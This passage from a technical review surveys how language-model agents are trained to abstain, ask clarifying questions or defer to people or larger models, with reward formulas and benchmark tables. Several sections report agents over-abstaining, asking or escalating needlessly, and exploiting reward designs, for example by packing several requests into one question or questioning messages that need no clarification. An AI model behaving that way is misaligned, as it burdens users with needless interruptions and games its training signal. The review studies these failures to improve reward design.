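The table shows results on Natural Questions. The last column gives each version's score per 100 questions, with the same +1, 0 and −1 scoring for all versions.

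| Model | Training | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 for correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
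| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 for correct, otherwise 0 | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |

Much of the extra abstention was reasonable by this score. Qwen was right so seldom that it gained points by abstaining on 83% of questions. Llama's result is better evidence of overuse, because the KARL version abstained less and still scored higher on the reward used to train the other version. The gap was wider on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions neither version had trained on, where the KARL version scored +48.2 and the other version +35.0.

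KARL, Gao and colleagues' remedy, scores an abstention based on the other attempts in its group. Abstaining scores +1 if no attempt in the group is correct, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one is. To keep the model from abstaining too often early on, the first stage of training scores some of the questions 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, the model learns nothing from groups with only errors and abstentions, because every attempt scores 0.

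*To Answer or to Abstain* adjusts the reward for refusing according to how often the search agent refuses overall. The reward starts higher on questions the agent is less likely to get right. It then falls towards −1 if refusals in a batch exceed the expected rate and rises towards 1 if there are too few, a reversal that Composer's reward lacked.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues don't let their model abstain during training. It must answer every question and report its confidence as a probability. Developers apply a threshold only once the model is in use, when it withholds any answer with a confidence below, say, 0.82.

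Training scores the model's reported confidence, c, with a Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time scores best on average by reporting 0.7. Training still scores reports that are too low and pushes them up, so the model cannot stop answering and stop learning.

If the Brier score were the only reward, a model that is right less than half the time could raise its score by answering worse. A model that reports its accuracy honestly scores 0.79 on average if it is right 30% of the time, but 0.91 if it is right 10% of the time, because its failures are easier to predict. The researchers therefore add a reward for correct answers, which must have a weight above 1 to remove this incentive. With their weight of 2, the two scores become 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

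The share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer at the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%. A small added component read the model's confidence from its internal state. The researchers did not test confidence that the model states in words, which may be less reliable.

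### From abstention to questions

The theorem is about abstention, and Che and colleagues did not train agents that ask questions and receive replies, so extending their result to such agents is an inference. The inference is most plausible when scoring stops once the agent asks a question, because every question then earns the same fixed score, as an abstention does. Some rewards for coding agents may work this way, and Composer's behaviour is consistent with that.

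When the user replies and the attempt continues, the final score depends on the question, the answer and the work that follows. Scores therefore still vary among attempts that contain questions, which provides a training signal. An agent may also ask constantly in this setting, even without any failure in the training process, because constant asking earns the maximum reward if questions are free and the replies are correct.

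If an agent asks in 99% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include one without a question. The agent therefore has few chances during training to learn that acting alone would have gone just as well. If designers later penalize questions, it may be slow to ask less, just as an agent that never asks is slow to learn the value of asking.

The same repair could work here too. In every training attempt, the agent could predict its chance of success and then act, in a test environment where mistakes do no harm. Developers could then set the threshold for asking according to how busy the user is, without retraining the model. But this prediction supplies only p. The agent would also need to estimate r, because even when it is likely to fail, asking doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer either.

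### Unnecessary requests in other agents

Researchers have documented needless requests in several other agents, though without tracing them to a training reward. One example comes from customer service.

*XYEval* (2026) includes a conversation from the airline part of τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, in which a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already taken place. The agent checks the booking and notes that the policy forbids a refund. The customer asks whether the agent is calling them a liar and insists on a supervisor, and the agent transfers them. Under the break-even rule, this transfer is over-escalation if the supervisor can only repeat the policy. But a company might reasonably want an angry customer to reach a person, and one conversation doesn't show how often such transfers happen.

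Pu and colleagues report that in LHAW, GPT-5.2 improved a great deal by asking questions, but gained far less per question than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Models that seldom asked needless questions were much more likely to miss necessary ones. More elaborate prompting methods, such as having the model plan before acting, also tended to produce more questions, so some overuse comes from the instructions a model is given.

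Small models can ask too much before anyone trains them to ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents called an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter clarifying model an average of 4.2 times per task. After the model was trained with a reward for useful information, the average fell to 1.3 and success rates rose slightly.

Making escalation available does not by itself cause much overuse. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with faults planted in the computing environment. Some faults, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change, needed a person's help. Others disappeared if the agent tried again. The agents attempted each task with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. Using the tool ended the attempt and carried no penalty, but none of the models had been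 trained on a reward that made escalating the safe choice.

On faults that needed a person, the tool reduced the share of attempts that ran to the step limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of agents that stopped before they had enough evidence of such a fault also fell slightly, from 1.34% to 0.85%. Agents overused the tool on temporary faults, where ten of roughly 1,600 attempts ended in a request for help although retrying would have worked. All ten failed the tests, and nine came from GPT-5.6 Terra. Its success rate on these tasks fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop too small for the researchers to rule out chance.

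## Rewards that put a price on each question

An agent learns to ask too much when questions carry no penalty, and too little when nobody replies. A designer can correct for both by having a simulated user reply to every question and subtracting a penalty from the reward each time. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, which may differ from the real burden of asking. If the two match, and the reward also counts the harm done by errors, an agent that maximises its reward will follow the break-even rule. Most rewards that researchers have tried differ from this in some way, which shifts the point at which asking becomes worthwhile.

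### A price the model can read

The plainest design subtracts the price from the score for the final answer. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant with the reward

accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the final answer).

Accuracy measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second penalty is on length, because the assistant can avoid guessing or asking by listing an answer for each thing the user might have meant, which makes the reply longer. Leaving length aside, a question that would raise expected accuracy by δ points is worth asking when δ > α. This is the break-even rule with V = 100 and L = 0.

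Both penalties, α and β, appear in the prompt, so one model can serve people who mind questions to different degrees. For example, a driver listening to the replies may prefer a short question to a long list, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. In training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model played both the assistant and the user, and the assistant could ask at most one question. For each query, the researchers generated 192 conversations at randomly chosen prices. At each pair of prices, they found the sequence of moves, such as asking and then answering, that earned the most on average across everything the user might have meant. Averaging kept them from choosing a sequence that did well only because of a lucky guess at one user's meaning. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed the chosen sequence.

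The table compares how often the trained model asked questions on AmbigQA at each penalty for asking with how often two larger Google models did when they were only given the penalties in a prompt.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |

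Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for each question rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but adjusted much less than the trained model. At penalties it had never seen, the trained model asked at rates between those for the neighbouring penalties. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer models may respond better to penalties.

Even when questions carried no penalty, the trained model asked about only 55% of the queries. This is consistent with the break-even rule, because a reply does not always help. When Berant and colleagues made the untrained model ask one question every time, its accuracy rose by 2 points on ambiguous AmbigQA queries and fell by nearly 4 on clear ones. On PACIFIC, the financial questions also used to train CIGAsk, accuracy rose by 10 points on ambiguous queries and fell by about 3 on clear ones. Asking about an ambiguous PACIFIC query was therefore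 worthwhile on average with a penalty of 2 per question, but not with a penalty of 20.

The trained model's overall rate of asking was about right. On PACIFIC, it asked questions about 43% of the ambiguous queries and 21% of the clear ones, and the best choices in hindsight would have put those rates at 43% and 16%. Its individual choices were much less reliable. When α rose from 0 to 20 on PACIFIC, the model made 62% of the changes it should have made to which queries it asked about, and 58% of the changes it made were correct. On AmbigQA, the figures were 45% and 49%. Changing α therefore gives better control over how often this model asks than over which queries it asks about.

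### Paying for each gap found

Elfeki and colleagues left the finished task out of the reward altogether. They wanted to raise Ask-F1, the HiL-Bench score that balances precision and recall. But it is a single number for the whole attempt, so it gives the model little guidance about individual questions. They trained on a substitute with two parts:

- Each question earns 0.3 if it targets a gap, and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a gap already resolved.
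- At the end, the attempt earns the share of gaps found, from 0 to 1.

If a task has four gaps, finding one also adds a quarter to that share, so a hit is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Let h be the chance that a question hits a new gap. Asking earns 0.55h − 0.1(1 − h) on average, which is above zero when

h > 0.1/0.65 ≈ 15%.

A question breaks even when its chance of a hit is about 14% for a task with three gaps and 17% for one with five. A model therefore gains by asking even when it expects most of its questions to miss. The researchers made the reward for a hit larger than the penalty for a miss so that the model would try many questions during training.

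The substitute sometimes ranks agents in a different order than Ask-F1 does. The table compares four ways of handling a task with four gaps.

| Questions asked | Gaps found | Training reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 14 | 4 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 50 | 4 | −2.4 | 15% |

An agent that asks 14 questions and finds every gap earns a slightly higher training reward than one that asks two perfect questions and stops, but its Ask-F1 is much lower. The training reward is arguably the better guide in this case, because an agent that misses two gaps will fail the task. Both measures penalise an agent for asking 50 questions.

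The reward also withholds the final bonus from an agent that found no gaps, which the researchers describe as a safeguard against never asking. This rule has no effect, because such an agent's share of gaps found is already zero. The reward discourages silence simply because silence earns 0 and a question with a better than 15% chance of a hit earns more on average.

One version of Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. Both were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On 30 held-out tasks in each domain, the trained versions asked more accurate questions, found more of the gaps and completed more tasks than the original model. Each version also asked better questions in the other domain, though these gains were smaller.

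The rise in completed tasks is notable because the reward did not depend on completing them. An agent that found every gap and then submitted a broken query would have received the full reward. But each domain had only 30 held-out tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points. The experiment also did not include a model trained on task success alone with the same simulated person answering, so it cannot separate the effect of the penalty for each question from the effect of having someone to ask.

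Elfeki and colleagues take the transfer between domains as evidence that the model learned a general ability to detect what it cannot resolve by itself. A simpler explanation is that it became more willing to ask, which helps on any HiL-Bench task because each has at least three gaps. Greater willingness alone would probably not have made its questions more accurate, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the model was never trained or tested on a task that required no questions.

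### When even a free question is not worth asking

A household robot does face such cases. It may already know from previous days that a person wants a mug fetched at nine in the morning. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, reward a robot according to whether it asked and whether it needed to, where c is the price of a question:

| | Acting alone would be right | Acting alone would be wrong |
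|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asks | −c | 1 − c |

Let p be the chance that skipping the question is correct. Acting alone earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Asking earns (1 − p)(1 − c) − pc = 1 − p − c. Asking is therefore better when

p < (2 − c)/3.

When c = 0, the threshold is two thirds, so a robot that is 80% sure about the mug should act without asking, even though asking carries no penalty. Acting would earn 0.6 on average and asking would earn 0.2. Asking earns less because, as the lower left cell shows, the robot gets nothing for the help it gives after an unneeded question, even though the person still receives the mug. An unneeded question therefore loses the robot the 1 point for acting correctly alone, in addition to c. Under the ordinary break-even rule, the robot would still earn that point after asking.

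| Price c | PACT: ask if p is below | Break-even rule with V = L = 1: ask if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | never | never |

Under the break-even rule, PACT's reward is equivalent to a penalty of 2(1 + c)/3 per question, so a question has an effective penalty of 0.67 even when c is zero. This may suit people who find a needless question from a robot especially irritating. But if a designer measured the burden of an interruption and entered it as c, the reward would count the burden of needless questions twice, and the robot would ask too rarely.

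The experiments simulated ten people in their homes, with each day divided into twelve hourly steps. At each step, the robot watched the person start an activity and worked out what help they would want next. It could ask about the person's overall goal or the specific help needed, up to a daily limit. At the end of each day, reinforcement learning updated the robot's two asking policies, one for each kind of question.

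He and colleagues compared this version with one that never asked and with seven other ways of deciding when to ask. The versions that could ask generally gave better help than the one that never did. The reinforcement-learning version was highly accurate and asked relatively few questions, often asking more at first and less as it learned a person's habits. A version that was only given two worked examples in its prompt was also accurate, but it asked more often than any other. A version based on learning to defer did about as well as reinforcement learning, so methods other than this table of rewards can also produce such behaviour.

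The score for comparing versions also penalizes questions. It divides the number of steps with correct help by the number of steps plus the number of questions. An extra question therefore raises the score only if it adds, on average, more correct steps than the score itself. A robot scoring 0.4 should ask if the question adds more than 0.4 of a correct step, and a robot scoring 0.8 should ask if it adds more than 0.8. The required gain doubles when the robot's score doubles, although the interruption is no worse for the person.

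### Rewarding good questions without a price

Acikgoz and colleagues trained SpeakRL, a booking agent, with a reward that neither penalizes questions nor scores whether the booking is completed. The agent writes its reasoning and its question inside separate markers. It earns up to 1 for using both markers correctly, plus a score from another language model that rates how relevant, clear and specific the question is. A response with reasoning but no question can earn only partial credit for format. Asking therefore earns more than not asking, however sure the agent is, so the implied break-even point is p = 1.

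Conversations became shorter after this training, falling from 8.1 turns to 5.8 on average, even though it should lead to constant questions. The success rate rose by the 20 points reported earlier. One likely reason is that the training conversations all contained an ambiguity that the agent had to clear up, so it practised asking where a question was useful. The test conversations came from the same collection as the starting material for training. An agent trained this way might behave differently with users whose requests are mostly clear. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that without a penalty for unnecessary questions, agents could learn to ask long or repetitive ones.

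Scoring each question may not have been necessary. The researchers also trained the same model on pairs of conversations with the same goal. In one conversation the agent asked and succeeded, and in the other it never asked and failed. This version succeeded 45.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the version trained with the judge, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate module, CLARITI, that writes a list of questions about a vague software issue before a coding agent starts work. Using the agent's success as the reward would have meant running the agent for up to 30 steps for every list of questions, which they considered too expensive. They scored the list instead, on the average of four measures:

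- the share of questions whose answers are not already in the issue;
- the share that are not generic or repetitive;
- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the answer appears in a fuller version of the issue;
- the average importance of what the questions ask for, with error messages weighted highest.

A list that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures earns nothing.

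Because every measure is a share or an average, an extra question raises the reward only if it scores higher than the existing list, as in the example of Composer's edits. If the first question scores 0.8, adding one that scores 0.6 lowers the average to 0.7, even if the answer would help the coding agent. CLARITI's number of questions rose from 1.5 before reinforcement learning to 3.0 after it, even though this scoring favors a single excellent question. The cut-off at 0.5 may have contributed, because a redundant question earns nothing by itself but can be part of a list of three that meets the cut-off.

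The table shows the results on 250 issues with details removed. A simulated user answered questions using the full issue, and the same coding agent did the repairs each time. The last column is the gain over asking nothing, divided by the number of questions.

| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 1.4 points |
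| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 2.6 points |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 4.8 points |
| None, full issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI, which has 8 billion parameters, effectively tied with GPT-5, resolving three more issues, but it asked 41% fewer questions. If a resolved issue is worth 1 and a failure does no further harm, CLARITI's questions were worth asking as a group as long as the burden on the user was less than about 0.048 per question. For GPT-5, the limit was about 0.026. Error information was the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions and 10% of GPT-5's.

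Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea between agents with AgentAsk, a module that watches the messages one language-model agent passes to another and can insert a question. The module receives a reward of 1 if no further clarification is needed after its question and −1 if it is. If this were the only term, asking would have a positive expected reward whenever the question was more likely than not to settle the matter. The reward also includes a penalty for asking again within a short period and a score for the whole task, added at the end. AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and added less than 10% to delay and expense.

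Under the first part of that reward, the module can earn points most reliably by questioning messages that have nothing wrong with them. Such a question earns 1 because it leaves nothing further to clarify, while letting the message pass earns 0. Only the penalty for repeated questions and the final task score discourage these needless questions.

### Where a price can fail

A penalty on questions controls only the behavior counted in the reward. The methods differ in what counts as one question, how much the person or system answering knows, and what the designer must supply to score the result.

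| Method | What counts as one question | What the answering side knows | What scoring requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elfeki and colleagues | One call to the asking tool, matched to one gap at most | The exact answer for every gap | A reviewed list of gaps |
| He and colleagues | One request about the goal or the help needed | The person's true goal and needs | The same hidden record |
| Berant and colleagues | One turn of any length | What the user meant | Every plausible meaning, with its answer |
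| Acikgoz and colleagues | One marked passage | The user's booking goal | A judge of question quality |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | One item in a list | The full issue | The full issue and a judge |

If the penalty for asking is too high, the agent goes back to guessing. In PACT's table of rewards, once the penalty c reaches 2, asking is never worthwhile, however uncertain the agent is. On a HiL-Bench task with four gaps, raising the penalty for a miss from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the chance of a hit needed to break even from 15% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 hit a gap with about 28% of its questions on the software tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex with 25% on the database tasks. If a model with either record trained at the higher penalty, its questions would lose points on average, and it could learn to stop asking before it learned to ask better. At the actual penalty, every model in the benchmark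 asked accurately enough to gain points.

There is little direct evidence that pricing questions makes agents stop asking again. The model of Berant and colleagues asked about a third as often at a price of 20 as when questions were free, but much of that reduction was correct, since few questions raised its accuracy by 20 points. None of these researchers trained separate agents at increasing prices to find where they stop asking. Letting the model read the price makes excessive silence easier to correct, because a person can lower the price without retraining the model. A strict limit on questions is less flexible. PACT's robot cannot ask once it has used up its daily allowance, however badly it needs to, although it can see how much remains and could learn to save some.

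An agent can also ask fewer questions by putting more into each one. The reward used by Berant and colleagues would encourage this if users needed to clarify several things, since it penalizes longer final answers but not longer questions. Most of their queries were unclear in only one respect, so the model had little reason to try it in their experiments. Elfeki and colleagues blocked this tactic by crediting each question with at most one gap and treating overly broad questions as irrelevant. An agent that asks about four gaps in one sentence earns 0.55, compared with 2.2 for four separate questions. This rule may be too strict, because a busy person may well prefer one message with four short questions to four interruptions.

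Agents do pack several requests into one question, though researchers have not traced this to a per-question penalty. In an example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano asked for the exact build process, the commands, the use of a Makefile, the sequence of file conversions and any custom scripts, all in what counted as one of its four questions. SpeakRL's questions started at around ten tokens (words or parts of words) and grew steadily longer during training. Acikgoz and colleagues see this as a sign of richer questions, but the agent could also have been adding requests that carried no extra penalty, and they did not measure how much work the questions gave the user. A penalty based on the number of facts requested, or on the time needed to reply, would be harder to avoid than a penalty per message.

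Simulated users may also make questions look more useful than they are. When PACT's robot asks about a goal, the simulated person's true goal replaces the robot's guess, so r is effectively 1. PACT cites tests in which real people matched simulated people's behaviour to the right personality descriptions 71% of the time. Those tests are evidence that the simulated daily routines are realistic, but they do not show that real people would answer questions as accurately. HiL-Bench's break-even chance of 15% also assumes that every question that targets a gap gets an answer. If real colleagues knew the answer only half the time, a question would need a 31% chance of targeting a gap to break even.

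CLARITI is the exception, because its reward includes whether the user is likely to know the answer. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed that part, the coding agent resolved 24.4% of the issues instead of 36.8%, barely more than when it asked no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. But removing that part only lowered the measured share of answerable questions from 37% to 34%. Before reinforcement learning, 38% of the question-asking module's questions were answerable, yet the agent resolved just 24.2% of the issues. That part of the reward evidently mattered, but probably not only by making more questions answerable. Even the fully trained module asked mostly for things that were not in the full issue or that the user had already said.

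Finally, the designer needs a way to tell necessary questions from unnecessary ones, and this can take more work than the training. Each HiL-Bench task went through five or six rounds of human review. The model that matches questions to gaps still rejects about 9% of valid questions, and in training the agent loses 0.1 for each of those instead of earning a reward. Berant and colleagues compare the penalty for asking a question with the accuracy it adds, so they don't need to label questions as necessary or unnecessary, but they do need a list of what each query could mean. Some of the meanings listed in AmbigQA were implausible, so they kept only the queries where another model agreed with the human annotators about the ambiguity. After further trimming, they had 1,776 queries for training.

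Deleting details from complete requests takes less work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a language model to do this to real software issues, producing 4,000 training examples. But the missing detail doesn't always matter, and in LHAW about a quarter of the deletions made no difference. To estimate which kinds of missing information hurt the coding agent most, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on 700 incomplete issues. The estimates overlapped so much that the researchers treat the order as a tendency, though the reward still uses it to weight each kind of information.

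PACT gets its labels from a record of what the simulated person wanted, which a robot in a real home would not have. If the robot asked a question, it could still learn whether the question was necessary by comparing the reply with the guess it would otherwise have acted on. If it acted without asking, it would learn of a mistake only if the person corrected it.

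## Learning to defer to a human or a stronger model

Learning to defer relies on training data that includes both the correct answer and an expert's answer for each case, a fuller record than a robot in a real home would have. A designer can use this data to train a predictor together with a rule for handing cases to the expert, who may be a person or a stronger model. Under Chow's rule, a system's decision to abstain is based only on its own chance of being right, while a learned decision to defer also depends on the expert's chance of being right on the same case.

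### When the expert is worse than an unsure model

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

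Suppose half the cases are pigmented and half are not. The model is right on 75% of the pigmented cases and 65% of the unpigmented ones, and the doctor is right on 90% and 55%.

| Policy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model keeps every case | 70% |
| Model hands over the unpigmented cases | 65% |
| Model hands over every case | 72.5% |
| Model hands over the pigmented cases | 77.5% |

A threshold on the model's confidence can produce only the first three policies, because with any such threshold the model always hands over the unpigmented cases first. A threshold of 70% produces the worst of the four policies.

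The best policy applies the break-even rule for doubtful replies, so the model hands over a case when (r − p)(V + L) > c, where r is the expert's chance of being right on that kind of case. If V + L = 1, c is the burden of a handover as a fraction of the burden of an error. At c = 0.1, the model should hand over the pigmented cases, where r − p = 0.15, but at c = 0.2 it should keep every case. It should never hand over the unpigmented cases, because the expert is less likely than the model to be right on them (r < p).

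Madras and colleagues prove that if the expert's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty. They compared the two approaches on data about whether criminal defendants reoffend. A second classifier with extra information stood in for the human decision-maker, and the researchers made it unreliable on younger defendants by flipping its predictions for them 30% of the time. The system that learned to defer handed over fewer younger defendants and more older ones, and it was more accurate at every rate of deferral than a system that only learned to abstain. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were also more accurate than either alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model. A real judge's errors would probably be harder to predict than random flips in one age group.

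### The system loss and the training loss

Let h be the model's answer, m the expert's answer and y the correct one. Let d be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it keeps the case. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The loss of the whole system on one case is

(1 − d) × [h ≠ y] + d × ([m ≠ y] + c).

The loss on each case is the model's error if it keeps the case, or the expert's error plus the burden of the handover, c, if it defers. If r is the expert's probability of being correct and p is the model's, the average loss is smallest when the model defers wherever r − c exceeds p.

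Training cannot easily minimise this loss directly. It adjusts the model's weights in small steps, and a small step usually changes no decision, so the count of errors gives no hint of which way to move. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth training loss. They treat deferral as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among K answers produces K + 1 scores, and a standard formula converts these into positive shares that add up to 1. If s_y is the share of the correct answer and s_defer the share of deferral, the loss without a handover charge is

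−log(s_y) − [m = y] × log(s_defer).

The first term applies to every case and raises the share given to the correct answer. The second applies only when the expert was right and raises the share given to deferral. When the expert was wrong, only the first term applies, so training raises the correct answer's share and leaves less for deferral.

When the expert is right, the two terms compete. At the minimum, each answer's share is its true probability divided by 1 + r, and deferral's share is r/(1 + r). The table applies these formulas to the two kinds of melanoma case.

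| Case | Share of the likelier answer | Share of the other answer | Share of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Unpigmented | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The system takes the option with the largest share, so it correctly defers on the pigmented cases and keeps the others. Mozannar and Sontag prove more generally that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the training loss leads to the same decisions as minimising the system loss. The loss of Madras and colleagues, extended to more than two answers, lacks this property. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the model trained with it never deferred. The model's loss on its training photographs fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so keeping every case gave a lower training loss.

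A simpler approach trains the model on its own, trains a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. This also works with unlimited data and a flexible model, but a limited model wastes some of its capacity on cases the expert could handle. To avoid this, Mozannar and Sontag multiply the first term of their loss by a weight α whenever the expert is right. In 200 simulated problems where the models were limited to straight boundaries, joint training with α = 0 was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the two models separately. With α = 1, joint training did no better than separate training. But the guarantee holds only for α = 1, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*.

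*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that earlier methods can fail to find a model and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when such a pair exists. It also proves that finding a good pair is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when the model and the rule are both linear.

### Undertrained predictors, bad probabilities and missing labels

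A low α makes the model neglect some cases on purpose, but training can also cause neglect by accident. Madras and colleagues multiply the model's loss on each case by the probability that the model keeps that case. If it keeps unfamiliar cases only 2% of the time, they have a fiftieth of their normal influence on training, so the model improves on them slowly. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) notes that an untrained classifier's predictions are almost random, so the deferral rule gives it little weight, which slows its training further. Giving the classifier a long head start also has a drawback, because its training may then be spread across every case instead of focused on those the experts find hard.

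Adding a penalty for each deferral can make it harder for a model to learn the correct answer. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's training loss, each option's weight is the worst option's loss minus its own. Suppose the penalty c is 0.1 and the expert is wrong. Deferring then has a loss of 1.1, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and the correct answer has a loss of 0. The correct answer gets a weight of 1.1, but every wrong answer also gets a weight of 0.1. With 1,000 possible answers, training on such a case pushes the correct answer's probability towards only about 1% and each wrong answer's towards about 0.1%. The correct answer is still the most probable, but a model trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another.

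*Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan et al., 2022) found this weakness and suggested training the model normally first. A separate deferral rule is then trained to predict whether the model's chance of error exceeds the loss from using the expert.

Having several experts causes a similar problem, even when handing over a case carries no penalty. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that each answer's share is then its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. In a pigmented case, the shares of the two answers differ by 0.26 with one doctor who is right 90% of the time, but by 0.05 with ten such doctors. In an experiment with photographs, the researchers added simulated experts who each specialised in five breeds of dog. The accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, although the added experts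 should have helped. The researchers' remedy is to count at most one expert per training case, the one the model scores highest among those who were right.

Even a system that defers on the right cases may give unreliable probabilities. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the estimate of the expert's accuracy is s_defer/(1 − s_defer). If s_defer is 0.6, the estimate is 1.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. In Verma and Nalisnick's test on CIFAR-10, the estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the images. Even after they capped the estimates at 1, the average difference from the expert's actual accuracy was 7.6 percentage points. Their own method uses a separate yes-or-no score for each answer and another for whether the expert will be right. It reduced the average difference to 3.0 points. Such errors matter most when someone later changes c, because the system then has to compare r − p with a new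 number instead of picking the larger share.

Expert answers are also laborious to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) observes that most theoretical work assumes unlimited access to experts' labels and costs during training. Mozannar and Sontag tried to use fewer labels. They had human labels for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and none for another 50,000, so they trained a model on the first group to predict when a typical annotator would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the second. The resulting system reached 96.3% accuracy and classified about half the images itself. The annotator alone reached 95.2%. A system that compared separately trained confidence scores reached 95.1%, but it saved more human work because it classified about 79% of the images itself.

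Other methods choose which cases to show an expert, as in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), or learn during use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes the second approach, learning from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. It also allows for experts who have a queue of cases.

### Small models that hand over to larger ones

With language models, the expert is often a larger model. The usual arrangement, called a cascade, runs a small model first and passes the task to the larger one if the small model's confidence is low. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) used image classifiers to compare this rule with deferral rules trained after the classifiers. The trained rules could do much better when the larger model was a specialist, when some of the training labels were wrong, or when the data changed between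 training and use. When the second model specialised in dogs, a trained rule learned to send it only pictures of dogs. Trained rules could also learn to give up on images where the first model's confidence was extremely low, rather than run the second model on them.

An early application to language-model agents came from robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers likely to include the right one. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The designer first tests this on situations where the correct action is known and uses the results to choose a cut-off probability. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action above the cut-off. It acts if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do.

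Suppose there are 99 practice situations and the designer wants the kept actions to include the correct one 90% of the time. The designer ranks the situations by the probability the model gave to the correct action, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th value as the cut-off. Say this value is 0.3 and the robot is told to microwave "the bowl", which could mean a plastic bowl or a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl is above it, and the robot uses that bowl without asking.

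The 90% guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the cut-off falls, more actions remain, and the robot asks more questions. But the guarantee is an average over situations like the practice ones, so the robot may do worse on an unusual kind of request. The method also does not weigh a question's burden against its benefit. The designer chooses a target, such as 90% or 99%, and the number of questions follows from that choice. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) combined the method with stored examples of reasoning about similar instructions, which helped the model narrow its choices and ask fewer unnecessary questions.

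### Estimating success while the work goes on

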